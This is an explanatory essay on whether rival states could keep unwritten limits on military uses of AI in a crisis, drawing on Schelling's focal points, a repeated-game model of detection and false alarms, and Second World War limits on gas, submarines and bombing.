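# Tacit norms that set some military uses of AI apart from conventional weapons, and whether they would hold in a crisis

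## Tacit norms, escalation and military AI: the basic ideas

Tacit norms in warfare are limits that rival states observe even though no binding text requires them to. States have observed such limits on crossing particular borders in wartime and, since 1945, on using nuclear weapons. Armed forces are now building artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons, intelligence work and cyber operations. This raises the question of whether rivals could come to treat some of these uses as different in kind from ordinary weapons, and refrain from them even in a crisis.

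Suppose two states, A and B, are in a standoff over a strait. A's software gets into the network that B's armed forces use to move fuel and ammunition, and the network goes down. Nobody has fired a shot. B's leaders have to judge whether a person in A ordered this, and whether it is worse than the cyberattacks the two states have made on each other for years.

Both judgements are hard. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper from unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, divides an "AI-powered military crisis" into initiation, action, effect and response. B can observe the action and the effect, but to choose a response it also needs to know what initiated the crisis. The cause could be a software error that A's engineers could find, an error that nobody can trace, a distorted signal, an order to disrupt the network, or a disruption that happened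 by accident or without authority. A's own leaders may not know which it was. A glossary compiled by the American participants in the same talks and published by Brookings (2024) lists this kind of confusion under "out of control" crises. In such a crisis, governments have little confidence about which of their own actions will escalate the conflict or whether the other side is escalating on purpose.

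A shared limit would help B make the second judgement. If both states already expected that neither would let software pick its own targets inside the other's military networks, B would know how seriously to take the event, and A would have known in advance how B would react. But the limit would also make an accident in A more dangerous, because B might read a software fault as a breach.

### What separates a tacit norm from its neighbours

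A tacit norm is a restraint that states follow and expect each other to follow, and it grows mainly out of their conduct. Its limit is the boundary between accepted and unaccepted conduct. The economist Schelling (2005) gives an example from the Korean War in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*. The United States never bombed airbases in China, and Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to bombing American targets, so that the sorties counted as North Korean.

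A treaty, by contrast, sets out in writing what is forbidden and binds the states that sign it. A political declaration is also written down but has no legal force. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) classes treaties as hard legal norms and declarations as soft ones. She distinguishes both from social norms, which are understandings of appropriate behaviour that states often leave implicit and seldom discuss in public. Schelling thought that tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than explicit ones because they exist in people's minds.

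Habits are harder to tell from norms, because in both cases an outside observer sees only that a state repeatedly does not do something. Lo, Ng and Lo, in *Reconstructing the Ladder*, note that China restricted its air force or left it out altogether in four conflicts, from the Korean War to the 1979 war with Vietnam. They argue that this pattern let China credibly threaten to escalate by adding aircraft, but acknowledge that the air force may have been too weak to be of much use. If weakness was the whole reason, there was no norm, and the restraint would have ended when the weakness did. Similarly, when states appear to avoid a military use of AI, they may be holding back, or the software may not be good enough yet.

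Fear of retaliation can also produce restraint, but only while the threat is believable. A norm should hold somewhat beyond that point. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (Sugden, 2021) reports that the political scientist Nina Tannenwald makes this argument about nuclear weapons, pointing out that nuclear powers have held back even against enemies that had none. In practice, norms and fear of retaliation mix, since expecting a harsh response to a breach probably helps keep many norms in place.

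A moral taboo is stronger still. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, describes a taboo as a belief that an act is wrong and dangerous, held to the point that people eventually stop considering it. She grants that the nuclear case fits the word imperfectly, since the nuclear powers keep the weapons and openly prepare to use them. T.V. Paul, another political scientist, uses a more modest term, a "tradition" of non-use. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* summarises his explanation, which is that nuclear states deter themselves because using the weapons would have horrendous consequences and damage the user's reputation. A tacit norm can rest on less than either a taboo or a tradition, because two states can keep one purely out of self-interest if each thinks it gains more from the other's restraint than it loses through its own.

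A tacit norm can also exist alongside an explicit agreement. Written agreements between China and India have limited the use of firearms on their Himalayan border since 1996. Soldiers there have still carried guns into skirmishes but, as Lo and colleagues describe, fought mostly with their bare hands or improvised weapons, sometimes stones. Each side still has to learn from the other's behaviour how far a brawl can go before someone reaches for a rifle.

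Human control over the use of force, meaning that a person decides on a given use of force or can effectively stop it, is also a partly spoken norm. Bode finds it in the guiding principles of a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, in the call to action from a 2023 international summit on military AI, and in an American political declaration. She finds no agreement on how much control is enough, and argues that states settle this by what they build and use. They began doing so in the 1960s, when low-flying anti-ship missiles threatened to outpace human crews and designers automated more of the defence. Operators of such air defence systems now often have only a couple of seconds to authorise an attack, and each state that fields one helps to establish that this is enough time. The 2024 commitment by Presidents Biden and Xi to keep decisions on nuclear use in human hands similarly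 leaves states to settle through practice how much control is enough.

### Escalation, firebreaks and crisis stability

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described it as a ladder of 44 rungs, with shows of force near the bottom and nuclear attacks on civilians near the top. States can escalate in more than one way.

- Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a limit, as Germany did in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of strangling the British economy.
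- It is inadvertent when a state means the act but does not know that the act crosses a limit that matters to its opponent, as when American-led forces advanced through North Korea in 1950 and brought China into the war.
- It is accidental when nobody intended the act itself, as when German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940 and the British bombed Berlin the following night.

The Brookings glossary groups the last two as "unintentional" escalation, but separating them is useful for AI because the remedies differ. State A can avoid an inadvertent step if B has made clear beforehand that its supply network is off limits. That warning doesn't help if a fault causes A's software to spread there from somewhere else, a risk that calls for testing and a way to shut the software down. It is debatable how much weight to give either danger. An analysis from the MIT Center for International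 Studies finds that truly inadvertent wars are rare, although incidents can escalate a crisis. This is a reason to doubt that one stray program would start a war by itself.

A firebreak is a limit between two classes of weapon or action that is clear enough to stop escalation from crossing it, such as the line between fighting an enemy's forces abroad and bombing its homeland. Sugden also counts the lines between military and civilian targets and between conventional and nuclear forces among the most salient. A state can impose a firebreak on itself, and opponents can share one, though they may disagree about what it means and when someone may cross it. Firebreaks can exist even within a nuclear war, and CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, cites Kahn's example of "no attacks on cities".

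The layout of equipment can also create a firebreak. CSIS's *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface* describes how the systems that warned of nuclear attack were once separate from conventional forces. Attacking them would have done little to hamper a conventional campaign and would have unmistakably signalled a coming nuclear strike, so an enemy had little reason to attack them.

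Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that waiting will leave it unable to respond. It is greater between two states that hide their missiles in submarines than between two that park them in the open. If the network in the strait had carried B's missile warnings instead of its fuel orders, B might have taken the failure for the start of an attack and felt pressed to act before finding out who, if anyone, had ordered it.

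### Limits on means and limits on effects

Schelling points out that "conventional", applied to weapons, can mean "ordinary" or "familiar", but it can also mean "by convention", as if people had agreed on it. Nuclear weapons are unconventional in both senses. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make them less powerful than the largest ordinary bombs, but the small ones still counted as nuclear. Whether a use of AI could stand apart from conventional weapons therefore depends on whether rivals would expect each other to treat it as different, regardless of how much damage it does in a particular case.

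A limit on effects rules out certain results, such as cutting off a city's power, whether by bomb, saboteur or computer code. A limit on means rules out certain instruments, such as software that chooses its own targets inside a military network, even if it only delays some fuel trucks. To judge whether A had broken a limit on effects, B would ask how much harm A had done, while for a limit on means B would ask what A had used.

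Means-based and effects-based limits are easy to confuse, because a state can want a limit out of fear of damage and still draw it around a means, which is easier to recognise than a level of damage. In 1963 Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official, defended the firebreak between nuclear and non-nuclear war as "a recognizable qualitative distinction that both combatants can recognize and agree upon". Sugden, who borrows a typology from Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, classes this as effects-based logic and Tannenwald's taboo as means-based logic. Enthoven's reason did lie in effects, since he saw no other obvious stopping place on the way up to large-scale thermonuclear war, but the line he defended runs between kinds of weapon.

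A limit on means can be arbitrary and still take hold. If a human hacker and an autonomous program bring down the same network for the same six hours, B's troops are equally short of fuel, so treating the two differently can seem arbitrary. The traditional military view supports this objection, since it holds that technology is neutral and everything depends on how people use it. Tannenwald shows that this view competed for years with the view that any use of nuclear weapons was wrong, and that the second view won only after a struggle. She writes that the line between conventional and nuclear weapons "did not always exist but had to be ...". Somebody has to make such a line matter, but the international texts that Bode quotes on military AI mostly call for human oversight of the technology, which is closer to the neutral view.

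A more serious difficulty is that military uses of AI are hard to observe, whereas a nuclear explosion leaves little doubt about the kind of weapon behind it. Colin Kahl, a former American defence official, writes in a reply to Sisson that AI has a "double-distinguishability problem". The same software, including offensive cyber tools, is likely to be in both civilian and military networks, and an observer can hardly tell a military drone or satellite that runs AI from one that does not. B can measure how long its network was down but may never learn whether a person chose the target. A limit on means is much weaker when neither side can check that the other is keeping it, and this counts against tacit limits on many uses of AI from the start.

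### Sorting military AI

A limit on a means of warfare has to specify that means, and the term "AI" is too broad to do so. Military uses of AI differ in function and in how much a person takes part. Analysis and decision support covers software that sifts sensor data, finds patterns or proposes courses of action. Target selection and attack covers weapons that find and strike targets. Cyber operations take place inside computer networks. Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use.

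Specialists also classify systems by the human's role. A human "in the loop" approves each action, a human "on the loop" supervises and can veto, and a human "out of the loop" is absent once the system is running. The table combines the two classifications using illustrative entries, some of which describe systems that no state is known to have.

| Function | A person approves each action | A person supervises and can veto | No person takes part |
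|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and decision support | An officer accepts or rejects each target that the software proposes | Software keeps a map of enemy forces up to date while staff correct it | Software passes its findings straight to a weapon |
| Target selection and attack | A drone waits for an operator's approval before it strikes | A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles unless an operator stops it | A munition circles, detects a radar and dives on it |
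| Cyber operations | A team approves each step into a network | Software moves through a network while a team watches and can halt it | Software picks targets and methods until it finishes or fails |
| Nuclear command and control | Software flags a possible launch and officers decide what to report | Software raises the alert level unless an officer objects | A launch order follows from sensor data alone |

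In an autonomous cyber operation, software chooses targets or actions inside another party's networks without a person approving each step. The term therefore covers both the second and third columns of its row.

The distinctions between these columns are less clear in practice. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the talks, warns in his reply to Sisson that in many systems with a human nominally in or on the loop, the human role often shrinks to formal approval or symbolic oversight. The Brookings glossary sets a higher standard for "meaningful" control: operators must make informed, conscious decisions, know enough about the target and context to judge whether the attack is lawful, and be properly trained on a weapon designed and tested for effective control. An operator with two seconds to respond to an alert would struggle to meet that standard.

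Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a weapon is operating autonomously or under human control. Bode gives the example of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone whose maker had advertised both autonomous and manual modes. After a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the drone to attack without human supervision, the company replied that an operator fully carries out its missions.

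Even "no person takes part" can be unclear, because governments can use pre-delegation, which means granting a commander or a machine authority in advance to act when set conditions are met. A's software may have entered the supply network with nobody watching, under permission that a minister signed a month earlier. A's lawyers and B's generals could disagree about whether a person ordered it, so a limit based on human involvement would have to specify whether permission given in advance counts.

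The strait example raises three questions about each of these uses. Could rivals such as A and B come to share an unwritten limit on it? What could they do in calmer times to strengthen that limit? And what would break the limit once one of them was losing, or believed it had only minutes to decide?

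## Why unwritten limits between enemies can hold

States A and B want to beat each other in the strait, but each may also want to keep the contest from growing into a war that does it more harm than the strait is worth. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, starts from this mixture of rivalry and shared interest. He argues that enemies can find limits without negotiating, as long as the limits are simple and conspicuous enough for both to pick out. His argument explains how a limit could begin. The theory of repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again, helps explain when a state does better by keeping a limit than by breaking it.

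### Finding a limit without talking

Schelling's first example is a couple who lose each other in a department store. The man can't just guess where his wife would like to go, because she will go wherever she thinks he expects her. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other will expect to meet there. Such a place is a focal point, a solution that parties pick without communicating because each expects the other to find it obvious.

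Schelling tried puzzles like this on a sample he admits was unscientific. When asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet someone in New York with no agreed place or time, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. He suspected that they chose the station partly because he had found them in New Haven, Connecticut. What seems obvious depends on who the parties are, so rival states with different histories may not find the same limit obvious.

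Players could still coordinate when their interests diverged. In one puzzle, two commanders each sent troops to a line on a map, and they avoided a clash only if they chose the same line. Well over half the players on each side drew their line exactly along the river. The 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines. In a version of the coin puzzle, matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, while matching on tails reversed the prizes. Of the 22 players who stood to gain more from tails, 15 chose heads anyway, since a mismatch paid nothing. Schelling concludes that enemies may have to accept a limit that favours one of them, because it may be the only one each can expect the other to choose.

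He applies this to war in *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length. Enemies in a limited war bargain over how they will fight as well as over the outcome. They do much of this through their actions, so each side's proposal has to be visible in the pattern of what it does and doesn't do, and can include little detail. When the United States helped the French in Indochina, for example, it sent equipment but no troops. Had it sent a few troops, observers could not have told how many more would follow.

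### Why "no gas" works better than "some gas"

The main European powers held back from using poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. Schelling asks whether they could have tacitly settled on any other rule, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been sensible or fairer, but unlike "no gas", they were open to interpretation. The two sides could have disagreed about whether a village full of troops was a military target, or whether an army that counterattacked was still defending. After the first gas shell, the other side would have had to guess which rule its enemy was following, if any, and a wrong guess could have ended the chance of agreeing on any limit.

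Limits that differ only in degree are hard to hold. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can drop to 50 and stay there, but if he drops to 49 the other side will expect him to keep conceding. A state that used ten nuclear weapons would have trouble explaining why it would not use an eleventh. Schelling proposes testing this by offering people a prize if they can all write down the same limit on nuclear weapons without consulting each other. He predicts that people who choose simple, all-or-none limits will match, and that few will match if they choose anything more elaborate. He gives no results for this test, so the prediction is a conjecture based on his easier coordination puzzles.

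On this reasoning, a rule that allowed autonomous software in an enemy's military networks "under adequate supervision" would have the same problem as a rule allowing "some gas", because each side would have to guess what the other considered adequate.

The simplicity of a limit also affects what happens after a breach. In Schelling's account, a limit has authority because each side has come to expect the other to observe it. States keep to it partly because they can't be sure they would find another in time if it failed. He thought the main inhibition against nuclear weapons might disappear with their first use in a limited war. A breach can also weaken rules that nobody has broken, because it is evidence that rules in general may not hold. The victim then has to consider what it will seem to have accepted if it does nothing.

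By Schelling's own account, his idea does not make limited war look any more probable and only shows where to look for the terms of an agreement. It is also easy to fit to past events. The economist Robert Sugden suggested in an interview with the American Economic Association that American inaction over Hungary in 1956 and the Soviet retreat over Cuba may have reflected a tacit agreement on spheres of influence, but fear of nuclear war would have produced much the same conduct.

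### Why each side must know that the other knows

Two enemies may both prefer to keep autonomous software out of each other's military networks and still fail to do so. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes a game in which two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 50, and if both are aggressive, each gets 20. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 40 and the friendly one gets nothing.

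A player should be friendly if they expect friendliness, since 50 beats 40, and aggressive if they expect aggression, since 20 beats 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, or outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing course alone. Both players are friendly in the good one and aggressive in the bad one. With these numbers, being friendly makes sense only if a player thinks the chance that the other will be friendly is at least two-thirds.

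So if A thinks there is an even chance that B will hold back, A should send in its software, even though A would prefer that neither side did. Learning that B shares this preference would help A only partly, because B is making the same calculation about A. A also needs to know whether B expects A to hold back, which depends on what B thinks A expects. Common knowledge removes this doubt because both sides know the limit, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. A rule that A's general staff adopts in private cannot create common knowledge, even if the staff sincerely follows it for years.

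One side can sometimes create the common knowledge by itself. Schelling imagines two people in a plane, one of whom remarks that if he had to meet somebody on the ground below, he would head for the highest hill. Then the plane fails and they parachute out separately. The other will go to the hill, even if he hates climbing, because both remember the remark and neither has suggested anywhere else. A state might likewise establish a limit without its rival's consent by announcing it, if the rival has obviously heard and has proposed nothing else.

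But a rival may have a motive for refusing to discuss limits at all. Leaders may be readier to start a war if they believe it would stay limited. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union might therefore reject any preparation for limited war, accepting that a war would be more destructive if it came, in order to make the United States more reluctant to start one.

### When keeping the limit pays

In Myerson's friendly-or-aggressive game, a player who is sure of the other's restraint has no reason to cross the limit, but real rivals often do. If B holds back, A may gain a great deal by disabling B's fuel network, particularly if B never finds out who did it. The prospect of losing B's restraint in future can stop A.

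To see how strong that prospect has to be, divide the standoff into periods, say of a month. In each period A receives one of three payoffs:

- R if both sides keep the limit.
- T if A crosses it while B still holds back.
- P if restraint has collapsed and neither side observes the limit.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. If A crosses the limit, B has a chance d of detecting it in each period. If A keeps the limit, B has a chance e of mistaking innocent or accidental conduct for a crossing. The weight that A puts on the next period compared with this one is δ (delta). It lies between 0 and 1, and it falls when leaders are impatient or doubt that there will be a next period.

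We assume that once B believes A has crossed the limit, restraint ends for good from the next period. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger". Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *Discounted Repeated Games* defines it as cooperating until anyone deviates and then defecting forever.

The derivation takes four steps.

1. Since A always gets at least P, count only what it gets on top of that. The extra is R − P in a period when both keep the limit and T − P in a period when A crosses. It drops to zero once restraint has collapsed.

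2. Let K be the total extra that A can expect from always keeping the limit. A gets R − P now. With probability 1 − e there is no false alarm, and A then faces the same prospect again one period later, weighted by δ. So K = (R − P) + δ(1 − e)K, which rearranges to K = (R − P) / [1 − δ(1 − e)].

3. Let C be the total extra from crossing in every period until B notices. By the same reasoning, C = (T − P) + δ(1 − d)C, so C = (T − P) / [1 − δ(1 − d)].

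4. Keeping the limit pays if K is at least as large as C. Multiplying out both fractions gives (R − P)[1 − δ(1 − d)] ≥ (T − P)[1 − δ(1 − e)]. Collecting the terms in δ and dividing gives the result:

**δ ≥ (T − R) / [(T − P)(1 − e) − (R − P)(1 − d)]**

The numerator is what A gains in one period by crossing the limit. The denominator shrinks when detection gets worse or false alarms become more common, so A needs more patience to keep the limit. If the denominator is zero or negative, A is never better off keeping the limit. The threshold is the same for a state that plans to cross once and then return to restraint.

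If B detects every crossing and makes no mistakes, the formula reduces to (T − R) / (T − P). Myerson works through such a case with payoffs of 30 for mutual restraint, 50 for crossing and 20 after collapse, and gets the same threshold as the formula, two-thirds.

In the table, R is 3 and P is 1. T is 5 in calm times, so the three payoffs match those in the slides by Jackson and colleagues. In a lasting crisis T rises to 9, because crossing the limit might decide the outcome. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real states.

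| Situation | T | d | e | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, every crossing detected | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Calm, one crossing in four detected | 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Calm, one in four detected, some false alarms | 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Crisis, every crossing detected | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Crisis, one crossing in four detected | 9 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Crisis, one in four detected, some false alarms | 9 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.05 |

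In this example, poor detection weakens the limit more than the crisis does. A state that values next month's benefits at 80 per cent of this month's would keep the limit even in the crisis if every violation were detected. If only one violation in four were detected, it would reach the point where breaking the limit becomes worthwhile even in calm times.

In the last row the threshold is above 1, so no degree of patience is enough to keep a state from crossing the limit. Suppose a state values all periods almost equally. If it keeps the limit, it can expect about ten periods before a false alarm ends restraint, each worth 2 more than collapse, or 20 in total. If it crosses, it can expect about four periods before B catches it, each worth 8 more than collapse, or 32 in total. In calm times each period of crossing is worth only 4 more than collapse, or 16 in total, so a patient state keeps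 the limit.

More generally, restraint is possible for a patient enough state only if d(R − P) is greater than e(T − P). With these payoffs, in calm times a real crossing has to be more than twice as likely as innocent conduct to set off the collapse, and in a crisis more than four times as likely. Catching more crossings helps only if it does not produce too many false alarms. If B reacted to every suspicious fault in its network, it would catch everything A did, but A would have less reason to hold back because it would probably be blamed anyway.

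The figure of 1.05 also depends on the crisis lasting. If the crisis lasted only one period and A expected calm without false alarms afterwards, a δ of about 0.95 would be enough, because A would have something worth preserving once the crisis ended.

The last row doesn't prove that restraint is impossible, for two further reasons. The first is a general result called the folk theorem. *Lecture 8*, from a course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024), summarises it as showing that players who are patient enough can cooperate even when the quality of monitoring stays fixed. This doesn't contradict the table, because the theorem allows penalties that hurt the suspected player and benefit the other, whereas under grim trigger both players lose whenever either is suspected. Two states could in principle do better by agreeing that a suspected offender pays compensation, but it is hard to picture a government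 in the middle of a standoff compensating its rival for something it may not have done.

The second reason is that people seem to cooperate more than theory predicts when they have unreliable information about each other's choices. In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) had people in a laboratory play a repeated game of this general kind while that information became less reliable. The players earned less as the noise increased, as the theory predicts, but at high levels of noise they earned more than the theoretical maximum. However, laboratory players risk only small sums and don't answer to military superiors.

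### What the model leaves out

The model is built on the assumption that A and B agree on where the limit lies. If they don't, A can keep to its own version of the limit and still cross B's. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control means for AI-enabled weapons. She adds that the opacity of AI makes it hard to define what would count as a deliberate violation. In the model, this kind of disagreement would look like a high e, but better sensors would not reduce it, because B would be seeing A's conduct correctly and judging it by a different rule.

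Myerson gives a reason to expect such disagreements. A society coordinates well when its members treat their own rules as universal, but this habit makes it harder for them to recognise that another society has different rules. *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion*, a chapter in a history of American strategic thought, similarly objects that Schelling's idea of bargaining presupposes a shared process for reaching agreements, which enemies may lack.

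Grim trigger also rules out forgiveness, but real states often answer a breach with a reprisal and then return to the old rule. In the extracts that Isegoria reprints, Schelling describes reprisal as a form of restraint, since a retaliating state uses something it had been withholding and could withhold again. He also notes that states tend to reply in kind, for example by answering travel restrictions on their diplomats with similar restrictions.

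Forgiveness lets restraint recover from a false alarm, so over time both sides gain more. But it also weakens the punishment for each crossing. In the calm case with perfect detection, if restraint lapses for only two periods after a breach, A gains 2 by crossing and then loses 2 in each of the next two periods. A is then deterred only if its δ is at least about 0.62, compared with 0.50 when the collapse is permanent. A state that forgives quickly therefore relies on its rival being more patient.

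The model has only two players, and they see the same evidence. In practice, a third state or a criminal group could break into B's network and A could be blamed. B might also detect that A had crossed the limit but keep quiet to protect its sources, so A would not know whether B had noticed. Wolitzky treats both complications, many players and private information, as separate problems in the theory.

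The model also omits domestic politics, since each state in it is a single decision-maker. A real government has to get its own agencies to obey a limit that it may never have written down. B's leaders may be free to forgive a breach that stays secret, but may have to retaliate if the public learns of it, even when they would rather let it pass. A's leaders may care more about staying in office for the next month than about the next ten years of the rivalry, which would give the state a lower δ than its long-term interests suggest.

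### Interests or identity

In the explanation so far, each state keeps the limit because it would lose too much by breaking it. Constructivists, including Tannenwald, Martha Finnemore and Richard Price, who has studied the prohibition on chemical weapons, think this misses much of what a norm does. They hold that norms change what states regard as legitimate and what kind of state they take themselves to be. Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, define norms as expectations of proper behaviour by actors with a given identity. A government that sees its country as a responsible power may refuse an act because responsible powers don't do such things, even if no one would find out.

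Myerson resists explanations of this sort. In his account, culture shapes which equilibrium people expect but does not change their preferences. He worries that if a theorist can simply assume new preferences, every social problem has an easy answer, such as teaching the powerful to love justice. The warning is fair, because if the only evidence that a state has absorbed a norm is that it keeps the norm, the explanation is circular. Constructivists need separate evidence, for example records of what leaders told each other in private.

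The two accounts predict mostly the same conduct in ordinary times, since a state with good reasons of both kinds will hold back on either view, but they predict different conduct in crises.

| Situation in a crisis | If interest sustains the limit | If identity sustains the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A is nearly certain that B could not detect a crossing | A crosses | A holds back |
| B has no means of retaliating | A crosses | A holds back |
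| B crosses first | A drops the limit too, or finds another way to make B pay | A may keep the limit and condemn B for breaking it |
| The gain from crossing rises sharply | A crosses once the gain outweighs the future loss | A holds back for longer, and crosses when its leaders can present the act as legitimate |
| A new government takes over in A, with the same forces and the same enemy | A's conduct stays much the same | A's conduct may change along with its leaders' idea of their country |

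The sharpest difference is in the first row. If d is zero, the threshold in the model is never below 1, so self-interest alone cannot sustain a limit that nobody can monitor, but identity could. Suppose A's leaders count acting out of character as a loss of 3 points. They would then turn down the calm-time gain of 2 even if they were sure of escaping notice, but that loss alone would not make them turn down the crisis gain of 6. Treating identity as a loss therefore raises the gain needed to break the limit, but a large enough gain would still break it. Many constructivists would object to treating identity this way, since leaders under a taboo of the kind Tannenwald describes never get as far as weighing the option.

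Isegoria's extracts offer some support for both reciprocity and absorbed norms as reasons why enemies observe limits. Schelling observes that the governments fighting the Second World War followed the Geneva rules on prisoners to a remarkable extent, though many showed little sense of moral obligation. He infers that each wanted decent treatment for its own captured soldiers in return. He also says that even people who think the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is sentimental folly will catch their breath when someone first uses a nuclear weapon in anger, and that the size of the explosion will not explain why. That reaction sounds more like an absorbed norm than a calculation.

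The accounts can also describe different stages of the same limit. Schelling says little about how a distinction becomes obvious, which is what constructivists study. Finnemore and Hollis list incentives, persuasion and socialisation as the tools that spread a norm, so a rule that states follow at first out of self-interest could later become part of how they see themselves. Finnemore and Hollis stress that this happens through long interaction within particular groups, that announcing a norm is unlikely to produce it, and that failure may be the most common outcome. States have had little time to develop norms for military AI in this way. If A and B kept their software out of each other's networks today, they would probably do so out of self-interest, and the limit would be only as strong as their ability to detect a crossing and to recognise an accident.

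## Earlier limits on weapons, kept and broken

Between the two world wars, diplomats and much of the public condemned three ways of fighting as inhumane: using poison gas, bombing non-military targets from the air, and sinking merchant ships by submarine. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro points out in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) that states entered the Second World War wanting to limit all three, even though they thought each militarily significant. The submarine limit broke soon after the fighting began and the bombing limit broke in 1940, but the main European powers never used gas against each other on the battlefield. The limit on nuclear weapons did not yet exist when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but no state has used them in war since.

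Treaties covered gas and submarines, so these limits were not purely tacit, but nobody could enforce the treaties in the middle of a war.

### Two limits that failed through exceptions

Under a protocol signed in London in 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. A cruiser could do this fairly easily, but a submarine had no room for another ship's crew. It also had to surface to give a warning, and on the surface even a small gun could sink it.

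Germany had already broken an older version of this rule in the First World War. It began sinking ships without warning around Britain in 1915, limited these attacks after American protests, and dropped the limits for good in February 1917. Its leaders expected this to bring the United States into the war but calculated that Britain would starve before American troops could arrive in strength.

The limit came under strain on the day Britain declared war in 1939, when a German submarine commander mistook the liner Athenia for an armed ship and sank it, killing more than a hundred people. Hitler ordered his submarines to spare passenger ships, but Germany denied the sinking, and the British government concluded that unrestricted submarine warfare had begun. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. Surfacing became more dangerous for submarines, and the German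 navy used that danger to argue for exemptions. Hitler granted them for one type of ship and one area of sea after another, until Germany declared a total blockade of Britain in August 1940. The United States had gone to war in 1917 partly over unrestricted submarine warfare, but it ordered the same practice against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The limit on bombing was vaguer. Lawyers had drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1923, but no state adopted them as a treaty. When President Roosevelt appealed to the warring states in September 1939 not to bomb civilians, Britain, France and Germany agreed on the condition that their enemies did the same. They could still attack military targets, many of which were in cities, and their crews could seldom hit what they aimed at. American bomber crews joked early in the war that they could hit any city if it was big enough,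 according to Wrage in *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms*.

Germany bombed Warsaw in 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940, and defended both attacks by saying that enemy troops were holding the city. The day after Rotterdam, the British cabinet allowed its bombers to attack oil and railway targets in the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. Limits on bombing were therefore already weakening when stray German bombs fell on London that August and Britain raided Berlin the next night. In September the German air force began bombing London deliberately, and by February 1942 British bombers had orders to treat the morale of German civilians as a main target. Until quite late, each government could describe its latest step as an attack on a military target or a reply to the enemy.

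### Why gas was different

The first limit on gas also had a loophole. In an 1899 declaration, the European powers promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Germany argued that cylinders were not projectiles. Both sides then used gas for the rest of the war.

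The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of poison gas in war, although Britain, France and others reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy broke the ban in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan broke it in China, both against enemies that could not retaliate with gas. In Europe the limit applied only to combat, and the German state murdered people with poison gas in its extermination camps.

The limit survived several tests on the battlefield. In 1940 Britain prepared to spray gas on its own beaches if German troops landed. In 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany, and they advised against it. Germany had nerve agents the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers wrongly believed the Allies had them too. In December 1943, German aircraft sank an American ship at Bari in Italy that was secretly carrying mustard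 gas. The accidental release killed dozens of people and nearly exposed Allied preparations, but the Allies concealed the cause, and neither side treated the event as the start of gas warfare.

### Legro's explanation

One might expect the strongest rule to last longest. In *Which norms matter?* (1997), Legro tests this idea using three measures of a norm's strength:

- Specificity is how clearly and simply the rule says what it forbids.
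- Durability is how long the rule has been in force and how well it has stood up to violations.
- Concordance is how widely states accept the rule, both in treaties and in what their officials say.

The submarine rule does best overall on these measures. It was precise, and nearly all the naval powers, including Germany, had accepted it. Yet it was the first to be broken. Legro argues that each armed service's organisational culture, meaning its beliefs about how to win wars, explains the results better.

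| Limit | Strength of the norm | Military culture | Outcome in the Second World War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Strongest | Germany's submarine arm wanted to attack trade; the British navy put its faith in battleships | Germany abandoned the limit within a year |
| Bombing of cities | Weakest | The British air force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland; the German air force planned mainly to support the army | Britain began bombing German industry in May 1940, and both sides were bombing cities by the autumn |
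| Poison gas | In between | Neither army liked gas or had built its plans around it | Both sides kept the limit on the battlefield |

Legro's theory also predicts how a military service will respond to an accident. If the service wants to use the weapon, it will stress the enemy's guilt, use the incident as propaganda and point out the advantages of escalating. If the weapon doesn't suit its way of fighting, the service will accept that the incident was an accident, suppress information that might inflame opinion and try to reassure the enemy. The concealment at Bari fits the second pattern, although the Allies also had ordinary reasons for secrecy.

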